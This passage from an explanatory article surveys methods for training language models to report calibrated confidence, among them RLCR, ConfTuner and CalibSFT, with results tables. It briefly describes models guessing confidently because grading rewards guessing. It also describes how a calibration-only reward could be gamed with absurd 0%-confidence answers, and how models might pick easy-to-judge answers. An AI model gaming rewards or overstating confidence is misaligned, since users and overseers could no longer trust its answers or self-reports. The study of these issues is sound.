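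They then tested GPT-3 on problems with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. It was much better at these, with a median accuracy of 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems. It raised its confidence, but not by enough to match. Its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for the best constant confidence from the training problems. Most of that gap comes from the change in accuracy, since a constant equal to GPT-3's accuracy on the new problems would have scored about 0.24. On multiplication and division, GPT-3's score of 0.155 was no better than the 0.153 for the constant from the training problems.

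Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their targets were crude. GPT-3 would learn to give low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong. The imaginary model that gives 90% confidence to every answer about capital cities, including "Sydney", has the same fault. Lin and colleagues suggested that rewards based on a proper scoring rule would be more principled.

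Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply a scoring rule without needing any target confidence. The model answers a question, and the researchers read the probability qᵢ that it would go on to state each percentage i from 0 to 100. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training penalty is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the model's expected Brier score when it samples a percentage from its own probabilities. Suppose it outputs 90% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4. If the answer is wrong, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Most of that comes from the 90%, so training makes "90" less likely after similar answers. Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to the true chance that its answer is right.

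They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts, then tested them on new questions of the same kind and on four other sets of questions.

| Model | Average ECE before | Average ECE after | Average AUROC before | Average AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
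| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

An order-preserving correction could not have produced the rise in AUROC. The gains were uneven. Qwen remained badly overconfident, and its ECE on school maths barely changed (0.131 before training and 0.130 after). Training also improved Llama's confidence reports in a different format. When Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, the trained model's average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original model.

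### Grades that reward guessing

Most post-training scores a model's answer but not its confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods instead of admitting that they don't know. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Any guess with some chance of being right, even a guess at a stranger's birthday, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

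They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They think that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. Instead, they propose that existing tests announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

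p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p > t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 70% sure should decline.

This argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would also call the guess 95% likely, because the stated number doesn't affect the score when only the answer is graded. Announcing a penalty for errors may not stop the guessing either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, models hardly changed how often they answered when the prompt described severe penalties. Developers would probably have to use scores that include such penalties as rewards in training as well as in tests.

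### Rewarding the answer and the number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a price on the stated number. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, reasons about its uncertainty, and states a confidence q. With y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in Maria's forecasts, so the expected reward is

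p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only if the model states q = p, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right. If a model can choose between an answer with p = 0.6 and another with p = 0.3, and states q = p, its expected score is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Giving the first answer with a stated confidence of 95% lowers its expected score to 0.24.

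Both parts of the reward are necessary. If developers rewarded only calibration, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence and have no squared error, while an answer given with an honest 60% confidence has an expected squared error of 0.24. With the logarithmic rule, this problem would remain even if developers also rewarded correctness. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an absurd answer at 0%. Squared error avoids this because it cannot exceed 1.

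Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with up to ten paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant ones removed. After training with rewards for correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. These figures imply that it stated about 100% confidence in almost every answer. With RLCR, it was right 62.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's ECE was still large at 0.21, but lower than the 0.46 for the correctness reward and the 0.40 for the model before either kind of training. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model also tended to give contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

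The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning did. Telling the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

### Separate rewards

RLCR gives the whole response a single reward, which mixes feedback on the answer with feedback on the stated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that improving accuracy and improving calibration push the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Its method, DCPO, therefore separates the two objectives.

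*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) presents CoCA, a training method in which the model states its confidence before its answer and each part is rewarded separately. The model responds to each question several times. The confidence tokens earn −(s − p̂)², where s is the stated confidence and p̂ is the share of those responses that are right. The answer tokens earn a reward only for being right. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, it should state 75% every time. This figure is useful for deciding whether to ask the model at all, but it can't distinguish the six right answers from the two wrong ones.

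A method called ReDoubt goes further and trains confidence only after reasoning training has finished. Wang and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen3-8B, training it on maths and testing it on eight maths datasets and eight non-maths datasets.

| Training reward | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
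| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.78 | 0.324 | 0.68 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.81 | 0.241 | 0.67 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.81 | 0.240 | 0.70 |

The four methods in the table that reward confidence did much better than rewarding correctness alone. A fifth, C3RL, lowered ECE only slightly and had a worse AUROC than the correctness reward. Separating the rewards had no consistent advantage, since DCPO had the lowest ECE in maths but the highest of the four in other subjects. All four remained poorly calibrated outside maths, so trained confidence, like a recalibration map, transfers poorly to new topics.

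### Models that never say 30%

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces. Before this training began, Qwen3-8B rarely stated a confidence below 50%. Wang and colleagues call this starting pattern a confidence prior, and show that it slows learning. If the model states the number cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the push that training gives to that number is

πᵢ (uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating cᵢ and J is the model's current average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" with probability 0.99 and "30%" with probability 0.01. Saying "30%" would be far better, but because the model so rarely says it, the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model said each equally often.

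In a training run with RLCR, ECE fell while AUROC did not rise, apparently because the model shifted its stated confidence among a few numbers it used often until the average was about right. However, the finished RLCR model had a higher average AUROC on the maths tests than the untrained model (0.82 against 0.72).

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before training with rewards begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, its right answers get a target of 90% and its wrong ones 40%, so the average across its responses is still 80%. They select equal numbers of examples for every target so that the model practises stating low confidence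 as often as high. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers. Starting from CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 elsewhere, and it improved ECE and AUROC for all five reward methods tested.

Cacioli had found a more extreme version of this problem in Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum. Cacioli preregistered a plan to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, convert the number of right answers into a target between 5% and 95%, and train the model to state that target. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan kept only questions on which its most common answer was right. The training failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that required stopping under Cacioli's own rules.

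The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence. Gemma got all ten answers right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%, so nearly all the remaining questions had a target of 95%, and the model could easily fit them by always giving 95%. Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, as an unplanned follow-up, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets, not from practice with the format.

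The rescued model was still not calibrated. It stated almost nothing but 5% and 95%, and was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. A recalibration map would help, because training separated the answers into two groups with different accuracy. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would lower the Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.175, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%. But accuracy stayed at 49.7%, so the better confidence reports came with worse answers. The result also comes from one small model and one training run.

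Training can improve a model's calibration enough that correcting its stated confidence afterwards adds little. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models, which were already better calibrated, by only 0.001 to 0.007.

### Better self-assessment or better reporting?

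A recalibration map changes only how we read a model's stated confidence, while training changes the model. Training could improve the model's estimate of its own accuracy or how it puts an existing estimate into words. Miao and Ungar found that the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence were almost unrelated in direction. They think the model already contains information about its accuracy but fails to report it.

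Lin and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated after seeing 50 solved examples in its prompt as after training on thousands, even though examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters. The names of the confidence levels also hardly mattered. Training worked slightly better with "john", "sam" and "matt" than with "low", "medium" and "high", as if GPT-3 were learning labels for a distinction it could already make. Cacioli's results are consistent with this. After the successful training, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774, below the 0.81 that a probe had achieved on the untrained model's activations, so the model need not have gained new information about its answers.

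Some of what models learn is about questions and answers in general rather than about themselves. Li and colleagues trained their Llama model to state confidence in GPT-4o's answers, and its stated confidence was better calibrated than GPT-4o's own (average ECE 0.097 against 0.164). A model can do this by learning which questions are hard and which answers look wrong. Damani and colleagues likewise trained a separate classifier to judge a model's written solutions, and on maths it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67).

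However, the RLCR model was better calibrated when it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty than when it skipped this step (an ECE of 0.03 against 0.09). The model therefore seems to work out part of its assessment as it writes, rather than only reporting one it had already made. Cacioli warns that a trained model may also choose answers that are easier to judge, which would raise AUROC without improving self-assessment. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping a model's answers fixed during training and fitting probes to its activations before and after. If stated confidence becomes better at predicting which answers are right but the probes do not, the training has probably improved only how the model reports its confidence.
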